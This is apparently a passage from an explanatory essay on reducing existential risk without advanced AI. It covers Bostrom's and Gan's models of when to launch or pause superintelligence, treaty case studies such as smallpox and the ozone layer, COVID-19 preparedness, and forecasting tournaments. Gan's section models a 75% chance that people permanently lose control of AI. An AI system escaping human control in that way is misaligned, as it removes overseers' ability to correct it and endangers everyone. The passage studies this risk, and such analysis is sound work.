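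The weakest assumption is that a single planner sets policy. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can make countries spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. Thorstad also criticized a draft, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current version answers his criticism. They acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result. The objection about rivalry seems right, so growth can replace AI as a route to safety only if countries also learn to restrain one another.

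The model does not support rushing to build superintelligence either. Its main result is about speeding up all technology, including protective technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from introducing a new technology, as a superintelligence launch would. In one variant of the model, introducing each technology carries a fixed risk, so going faster does not change the total risk, but stopping before the most dangerous technologies avoids the risk they carry. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually above zero and may be high.

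### How much safety a delay buys

The best wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the launch risk, which nobody knows. In the example with a background risk of 0.1% a year, if research removed only about 1% of the launch risk each year, humanity would do best to wait 79 years. The launch risk would then be 9%, and the overall chance of survival would be 84%. If research removed less than 0.4% of the launch risk each year, waiting would not be worthwhile.

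In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan extends this reasoning to the last stage of AI development by modeling the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI if development runs at full speed during this period, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

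In the model, a pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained each month, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of staying paused for that month. A pause during which researchers learned nothing would only add to the danger. A 12-month pause at the beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power used to improve AI is moved to safety research. After about month 16, even this kind of pause starts to backfire, because the current system is already dangerous and little of the risk lies ahead.

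Gan's pause is risky because the AI systems already in use could cause a catastrophe. At the start of the 18 months, this risk is nearly 3% a year, about 30 times the background risk implied by Ord's estimates for threats other than AI. Vaccines and food reserves would do little to reduce the chance of losing control of these systems. A delay supported by non-AI measures is therefore safest before such systems exist.

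Bostrom favors developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly once it is built, before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He favors a brief pause because he expects most of these gains to come in the first months.

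Gan's results give this only limited support. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, an immediate pause is still best. If, in addition, half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later systems, the best pause starts after about nine months and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. But all these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

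### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom recommends much shorter waits than Binder's model implies because he counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view). For those people, the main danger of waiting is dying of ordinary causes, as about 170,000 people do every day. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

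He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure aging and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

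This holds for any *x* below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the cure for aging, since it falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life.

Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall over time. These are some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives as best for people alive today:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
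|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is about eight months, whereas Binder's model gives 30 years. The formulas are nearly the same. In Bostrom's version, people should stop waiting when the launch risk reaches

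*r = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)*

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m₁* the death rate after a successful one. Bostrom sets *m₀* at 2.5%, which is 25 times the background risk in the worked example. People alive today would therefore accept a launch risk of almost 19%, instead of 1%.

The formula can also describe a superintelligence that does not eliminate all other dangers, if the aim is to maximize civilization's expected lifespan. If superintelligence halved a background risk of 0.1% a year rather than eliminating it, the acceptable launch risk would be 0.5% instead of 1%, and the best time to launch would be about seven years later.

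Most non-AI routes hardly change Bostrom's calculation. Cutting background existential risk from 0.1% to 0.02% a year makes little difference to people whose overall chance of dying is 2.5% a year. But if medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the wait before launch in the same example would grow from eight months to nearly 24 years under Bostrom's formula.

Bostrom writes that effective anti-aging treatments could push back the best date to launch superintelligence considerably, and that they might come from narrower AI or from medical progress without AI. If people became confident that a future treatment would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could expect to live that long. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He doubts that medicine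 could bring death rates down quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then time to reach most of the world.

The effect is smaller in his more detailed model, where safety research makes most of its progress soon after the system exists. In one scenario with an initial launch risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate immediately falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If people also care more about the distant future, the best pause is almost 15 years. Bostrom does not estimate how likely a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence, so his analysis does not show that people alive today need superintelligence to live much longer.

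### Häggström's objection

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to counting only people alive today. He finds this especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism by stressing the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Existing people, Häggström included, also care about what happens after they die, and he points out that a calculation based on their well-being leaves that concern out.

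Bostrom's paper allows for people who care about others, but only others who are already alive. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might want an earlier one for a grandparent, and Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets concern for people who have not yet been born.

Even modest concern for them would change the result. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and people are willing to give up a tenth of the life expectancy they would have under Bostrom's best launch date. By his formula for life expectancy, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The launch risk would then be about 6%, roughly a third of the risk at his best date.

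In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that other important factors would matter in deciding which launch date is best overall. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." Häggström is unconvinced by these disclaimers. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which question to study first, and worries that policymakers and AI executives will take the paper as a reason to hurry.

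Häggström also objects that most of the people whose lives depend on a superintelligence launch would have no say in it, whereas a patient can agree to risky surgery or refuse it. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population." Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but it does recognize that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. The same launch date could be a good gamble for an 80-year-old with cancer and a terrible one for a healthy child, which makes the question of who decides harder to avoid.

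## Institutional reform and international agreements

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a single planner is responsible for keeping risk down, but the real world has nearly 200 governments. Each would like the others to pay for safety, and each worries that a rival will cheat. Treaties and international bodies are the usual remedy, so their record is a good test of the claim that routes without advanced AI are too slow.

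An institution lowers risk by giving someone the duty to watch for a danger, the money to act on it, the power to inspect, and a penalty for those who break the rules. Inspection and penalties work together. Suppose a government would gain *G* by cheating, inspectors have a chance *d* of catching it, and it would then lose *L*. Cheating pays when

*G > d × L*

If the gain from breaking an agreement is worth $1 billion and the penalty is $5 billion, inspectors have to catch more than one violation in five to make cheating unprofitable. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty deters it.

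### Smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, and WHO's member states agreed unanimously the next year. Very little happened for seven years. WHO spent about $0.5 million a year on the campaign, or 0.2% of its regular budget, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. In India, vaccinators with quotas to fill repeatedly vaccinated the same schoolchildren and missed children who were not in school.

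In 1966 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) gave its smallpox eradication program its own budget of $2.4 million a year. When the new campaign began in January 1967, smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million of them. Staff gradually moved from mass vaccination to finding cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone nearby. The last natural outbreak occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

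The smallpox eradication campaign cost an average of $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, or about $300 million in total, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the program. Another chapter, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, reports that international donors gave about $98 million of this, twice what WHO had forecast. WHO estimates that eradication has saved well over $1 billion every year since 1980, according to Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020).

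WHO could not penalize anyone during the smallpox eradication campaign. When health officials stalled, its staff used persuasion and sometimes went straight to the head of state. But before WHO declared smallpox eradicated, 22 international commissions inspected 63 countries for hidden cases. Indonesia told its visitors in 1974 that they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries followed its example. Some governments suppressed reports of smallpox, but they gained no lasting advantage from it.

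Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, the rash made cases obvious, and people without symptoms did not spread it. Survivors were immune for life, and the vaccine was cheap and withstood heat. *Lessons and Benefits* calls this combination unique among human infections and warns against using the campaign as a template. Someone designing a pandemic virus would try to avoid most of these weaknesses.

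### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits these chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol has all four features. Scientific panels report every four years. Since 1991 a fund has given developing countries more than $4 billion to help them switch to other chemicals. Members must report their production, and they restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China without requiring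 access to Chinese factories, and emissions soon fell again.

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which is rare for a treaty (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances (Meteorological Technology International, *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years*). If current policies last, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere (Down To Earth, *Earth's protective layer on track to return to 1980s levels by mid-century*). The treaty came 13 years after the 1974 warning, and full recovery should come about 92 years after the warning.

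The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that incentives strongly favored the Montreal Protocol. American officials in the 1980s estimated that it would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone. These estimates depend on how officials value a life, but the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the choice of value hardly affects the conclusion. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes that they could sell.

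### Large asteroids

In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In 1998 NASA, at the urging of Congress, set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across within ten years. It announced in 2011 that it had passed 90%. For much of that time the search cost only about $4 million a year.

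Congress then set a goal of finding 90% of asteroids larger than 140 meters by 2020, but did not at first fund the telescopes this required. By the deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half.

NASA tested asteroid deflection in September 2022, when its $325 million DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period by about 33 minutes, and NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. But a one-kilometer asteroid of the same density has about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the test does not prove that engineers could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization.

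Detecting asteroids was the simplest of the institutional problems because one country could pay for the whole search, nobody is trying to conceal the asteroids, and no government wants one to hit.

### Biological weapons and climate change

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

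Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and visits to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. The objection has some force, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Ord noted in *The Precipice* that the convention's annual budget of $1.4 million was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In 2022 member states set up a new working group to reconsider verification.

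The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, shows what more money and inspection can achieve. By 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But they could not stop Syria from keeping undeclared weapons and using them.

Many people have monitored climate change, and an American scientific panel warned in 1979 that rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Governments agreed to a framework treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. The Paris Agreement has no penalties for countries that miss their targets. The Kyoto Protocol did, but Canada avoided them by withdrawing when it was going to miss its target.

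By the estimates Sunstein cites, Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The whole economy also depends on fossil fuels, whereas only a small number of companies made CFCs. The climate outlook has improved largely because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheap, thanks in large part to early government subsidies. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. It has 164 parties, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

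| Danger | Early warning or proposal | Result | Inspection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1958 | Last natural case in 1977 | Visits by international commissions | None |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | Treaty in 1987, full recovery expected by 2066 | Reports and air sampling | Trade restrictions |
| Asteroids over 1 km | 1980 | 90% found by 2011 | Telescopes | Not needed |
| Biological weapons | Before the 1972 treaty | Ban without verification | None | None in the treaty |
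| Climate change | 1979 | Emissions still above their 1990 level | National reports and satellites | None under the Paris Agreement |

Two features separate the successes from the failures. In the successes, the countries that mattered most stood to gain more than they contributed, even if others did less than their share. Outsiders could also check the result without the cooperation of a country that was cheating, or governments had little reason to refuse them entry. Penalties don't explain the difference, since smallpox eradication succeeded without any. Money mattered too, but mostly as a sign that governments intended to keep their commitments. Five famous cases can't establish a general rule, though they fit the inequality well.

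The successes took between 13 and 31 years from warning to treaty or result. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, roughly what Ord's estimates imply, a 20-year wait carries about a 2% chance of catastrophe. Treaties can therefore still be useful against a steady risk, but they may be too slow if the means to build a pandemic virus become widely available within five years.

### Preparedness and trust during COVID-19

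Covid-19 tested institutions that many countries had built in advance. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international commitments and political stability. The United States had the highest score in 2019, and more than a million people there later died of Covid-19.

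Early studies found that better-prepared countries had more deaths, but this result may have depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between index score and death rate in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, meaning that better-prepared countries then had fewer deaths.

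Well-prepared countries looked worse than they were because they count their dead more completely and tend to have older populations, whom the virus killed more often. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both distortions in 183 countries. They estimated how many more people than usual had died, then divided that by the number who would have died if each age group had faced the American death rate. The correlation with the index went from 0.11 before the age correction to −0.39 after it, a moderate link that accounts for about 15% of the differences between countries.

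But the result did not hold when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*. Several of the researchers had also helped produce the index. The parts of the index that predicted deaths best had little to do with disease. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60, compared with only −0.11 for the size and training of the epidemiology workforce.

The index may mostly reflect how well a country is run. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that across 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When rich and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was weaker and, in most years, no longer statistically significant. Early detection and a stable political and social environment still seemed to help.

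The best-known study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), compared 177 countries up to September 2021 by the share of people who caught the virus and the share of infected people who died. After adjustment for factors such as age, altitude, income and season, neither the index nor WHO's own preparedness scores had a meaningful association with either outcome.

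Higher trust was associated with fewer infections, but not with the share of infected people who died. In the model, infections worldwide would have been 40% lower (uncertainty range 24% to 51%) if every country had matched Denmark in the share of people who say that "most people can be trusted," and 13% lower if every country had matched Denmark's trust in government. Countries with more trust also vaccinated more people, which might be one way trust helped.

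Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also studied mainly advanced countries and found fewer deaths where both kinds of trust were higher, and little evidence that authoritarian governments did better. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found a similar link between trust and deaths within one country.

Bollyky and colleagues stress that the 40% figure holds only if trust itself caused the difference, which a comparison of countries at one time cannot establish. Low trust tends to accompany inequality and corruption, either of which might explain the difference instead. Some of the trust surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, so governments could have earned trust by handling the virus well. Adjusting for geography, climate and income still left about 60% of the variation in infections unexplained.

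Even if trust matters, nobody knows how to raise a distrustful country to Denmark's level before the next pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues argue that governments can build trust during a crisis, citing Liberia, where pastors, imams and youth leaders went from house to house looking for Ebola patients. A virus much deadlier than Covid-19 would probably frighten people into staying home whether or not they trusted the government, so the studies are better evidence about ordinary pandemics than about existential ones.

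### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members called for a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported that the United States took no part in the final negotiations. Governments also postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. The Pan American Health Organization explains that countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt this annex. After that, 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect.

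Negotiators working on the WHO pandemic agreement missed their original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on November 13, 2026 without a deal, though the Brazilian co-chair said there had been considerable progress, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March, and aim to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

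Drug companies and researchers want quick access to samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, while many of the countries likely to supply them had to wait for Covid-19 vaccines and now want a guaranteed share of the vaccines, tests and drugs in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal from African countries to keep samples and data under national or regional control. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the supplier's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the argument that companies can get the sequences anyway, saying countries will share quickly only if they can see what they will get in return.

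Delegates also disagree about more technical points. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) lists how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases to use, and what role an advisory group should have. These questions are difficult in themselves, and the answers also affect who gets what.

A finished annex would speed up the sharing of samples and might spread vaccines more fairly. It would do less against a deliberate attack. The agreement gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns or change national laws, and it provides no inspectors to search for secret weapons programs.

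### Representing future generations

People who have not been born cannot vote or lobby, so governments have little incentive to protect them. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four remedies:

- Research institutes and archivists inside government would study long-term trends and keep a record of what past policies did.
- Posterity impact assessments would require lawmakers to examine a bill's effects on future people before they vote.
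- Futures assemblies would bring together randomly chosen citizens to advise on behalf of later generations.
- A separate house of the legislature would represent future generations in making law.

The first two supply information, which governments can ignore, whereas a legislative house could block a law. But future people could not remove members who neglected them, so its members would have the same weak incentives as everyone else to protect future people, unless the designers found a substitute for elections.

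Government bodies set up to consider future generations have mostly been weak or short-lived. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could examine bills and ask for time to comment on them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him. Hungary appointed a more active ombudsman in 2008, then merged the post into a general human rights office in 2012. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future has existed since 1993, but it mainly produces reports.

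Wales has gone furthest, with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long term and an independent commissioner who reviews their work. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped a motorway project worth more than £1 billion that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the commissioner's opposition mattered.

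Courts may have more effect because governments must obey them. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the national climate law left too much of the burden to people living after 2030. Within months the government moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Nobody has measured whether any of these bodies reduced an existential risk, and most of their work has concerned the environment, where Ord thinks the existential risk is fairly low.

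### What AI can add to treaties

AI could help most with verification. Under the inequality for cheating, a tool that raises the chance of detection *d* makes cheating less attractive even if the penalty stays the same. An AI system could search satellite images, shipping records and scientific papers for signs of a weapons program, but inspectors would still have to visit the sites it flagged. Suppose 10 of the world's 10,000 biological laboratories work on weapons, and a system flags 95% of the guilty ones and 1% of the innocent. It would flag about 110 laboratories, and roughly 100 of them would be innocent.

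Governments might also doubt a system that a rival had trained. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's AI inspector would be unnecessary if a simpler device could inspect without revealing a country's secrets, which may be possible for nuclear warheads. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak described a way to check that a warhead is genuine by firing neutrons through it and comparing the pattern with a trusted warhead's. If the two match, the method is meant to reveal nothing about the warhead's design. Researchers later tested the idea on metal cubes. The method uses no AI, but both sides must agree on a trusted warhead.

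The treaty banning nuclear tests shows the limits of what better detection can achieve. Its network of seismic and other stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and a narrow statistical program now helps pick out weak signals that older software missed. Yet the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never taken effect because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

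Negotiators have long used computers. During talks on the law of the sea in the late 1970s, delegates argued about how much of their profit seabed mining companies should hand over. They used a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to see how each proposal would affect a mine's finances, which helped them settle the terms. The United States refused to sign the resulting 1982 treaty because it disliked the seabed rules.

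Current AI systems could build such a model faster and for many more questions. They could also help a delegation of two or three people keep up with hundreds of pages of drafts, which might matter to small countries in the pandemic talks. Whether they could help with bargaining is less certain. Cicero, an AI system from Meta, ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league of the board game Diplomacy in 2022, but players win that game by taking territory from each other. An AI negotiator with similar aims might get its own country a better deal without making agreement any more likely.

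Administrative work is the easiest to hand over to AI, which could translate national reports, compare them with trade data and draft questions for officials. This could help the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny secretariat. However, many of the convention's members fail to file the yearly declarations they have promised, and processing reports faster would not make them do so.

### Thinking capacity or incentives

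There is a good case that institutions lack thinking capacity. WHO's members agreed to eradicate smallpox eight years before they had an effective program. Many senior staff first thought the job was just to buy vaccine and organize vaccinators. The campaign succeeded after field researchers learned how the disease spread and it adopted a forked needle that let each vial of vaccine protect four times as many people. Better ideas can also change incentives. Substitutes made it cheap to give up CFCs, and a cheap way of verifying that biological laboratories comply would weaken the objection the United States raised in 2001. If AI can produce such inventions sooner, it could bring agreements forward by years.

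The argument that incentives are the main obstacle rests on cases where governments understand the problem but still fail to agree. They know that inspectors would strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and that the test ban's monitoring system can detect explosions. Pandemic negotiators know that poor countries want vaccines and that companies want samples. A brilliant adviser could suggest a new bargain but could not make either side accept less than it thinks it can get.

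The cases in this section fit the second answer better, although the two overlap. Ignorance delayed the campaigns against smallpox and CFCs, and conflicting interests stopped the others. AI can therefore complement treaties but not replace them, and it is most useful when it makes commitments easier to keep or violations easier to detect. Hassabis may be right to doubt that governments will act together, but the best-run treaties here needed no advanced AI, and the worst ones failed because of problems that advanced AI would mostly not solve. It could even make those problems worse, since a government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage has less reason to accept limits on its weapons.

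## Forecasting, prediction markets and public deliberation

Governments sometimes fail to agree because they judge a danger differently. Forecasting is meant to give them a better estimate of the danger, and public deliberation is meant to find policies that people with opposing views can accept. Both depend on a group judging better than most of its members. Neither needs advanced AI, although AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

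### Why a group can beat its members

Suppose three people put the chance that a country will test a missile this year at 90%, 60% and 30%. Their average is 60%, and the country then tests one. Forecasters usually grade such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. Lower scores are better. The three people score 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22, while their average forecast scores 0.16.

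The average forecast always does at least as well as the typical member, because

*error of the average forecast = average error of the members − variance of their forecasts*

In the example, 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. The variance measures how much the members disagree, so averaging helps most when capable people disagree for different reasons and their errors cancel.

Weighting forecasts by each person's past record can improve the result further. If the first person has forecast well for years and gets a weight of 3, while the others get 2 and 1, the weighted average is 70% and its score falls to 0.09. The records must be long enough to separate skill from luck.

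Discussion helps a group by bringing out facts that only one member knows. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would be at about 93%. The group can get closer to that figure by sharing their evidence, or a statistician can move the average further from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing.

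None of these methods removes an error that everyone shares. If 100 people each make a typical error of 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by two points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average will be off by about ten points, and adding more people will barely improve it.

### The Good Judgment Project

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasts in the 1980s after noticing that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. He collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years and reported in 2005 that they failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue.

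In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast several hundred world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone or in groups, with or without training, to measure which conditions improved the forecasts.

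In the Good Judgment Project, about an hour of training in probability made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. In the first year, people in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project then put its best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own, and most of them stayed well ahead the following year. An algorithm combined the forecasts, giving extra weight to recent ones and to forecasters with good records, then moved the resulting probability closer to 0% or 100%. The project beat IARPA's comparison group, a simple average of ordinary forecasters, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the competing research teams.

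The often-repeated claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets comes from comparing the project's best algorithm with an internal prediction market that seems to have had little trading. Part of the gap therefore probably came from the method of combining forecasts. The gains over the project's comparison group are better evidence, but they come from questions that mostly resolved within a year.

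### What prediction markets add

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 63 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 63%. Anyone who has better information can profit by trading, so the price can absorb new information within minutes. Traders who keep losing money have less left to move the price. In five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, prices on a small academic market in Iowa were closer to the result than 74% of the polls. Critics replied that polls do about as well once they are statistically corrected for how early they were taken.

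Prediction markets are no better than other well-run methods of combining forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's comparison, the market beat a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts, but the weighted and extremized average beat the market. When a market has few traders, one confident person can set the price. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets cover only a small range of questions of general interest and that traders exploit the wording of the settlement rules.

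Prediction markets are especially poorly suited to existential risks. If investors can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 2100 is worth only about five cents today, unless the market pays interest on the stake. Small probabilities are also hard to price. Suppose a one-year contract on a catastrophe costs one cent and a trader thinks the true chance is 0.1%. The trader could bet against the catastrophe by tying up 99 cents, but the expected return would be only about 0.9%, so the price would stay too high. A contract on human extinction would be priced too low, because nobody would be alive to collect, which makes it worthless to buyers at any level of risk.

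### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which their Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the dangers facing humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

Karger describes the design in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, which the organizers later merged. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons, and the organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

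Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the tournament rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. The median estimates are below. For each specific threat, they come from experts in that field if the tournament had any.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
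| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| The same, caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The two groups agreed closely about natural threats, which have a long record, so the experts' greater alarm did not extend to every threat.

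A separate survey after the tournament asked about pandemics. According to a summary by Hadshar and the institute, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, while Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3.3%. Ord's category is broader and his period ends in 2120, but only a very large risk of permanent collapse without extinction could explain a gap of more than 300 times. The superforecasters' figure for nuclear war was close to Ord's.

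These differences affect how long humanity should wait before launching superintelligence. Subtracting AI risk from the superforecasters' total leaves roughly 0.6% by 2100, or about 0.008% a year, less than a tenth of the background risk implied by Ord's estimates. In the worked example from Binder's model, this would lengthen the best wait from 30 years to about 55, while the experts' figures would lengthen it to about 40. Medians for different questions don't subtract exactly, and the extinction figures leave out other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent collapse, so the true background risk could be higher. But both groups' estimates allow more time for slow routes than Ord's do.

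### Why nobody changed their minds

Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they looked for support for what they already believed, particularly on questions about a future so distant that nobody could prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

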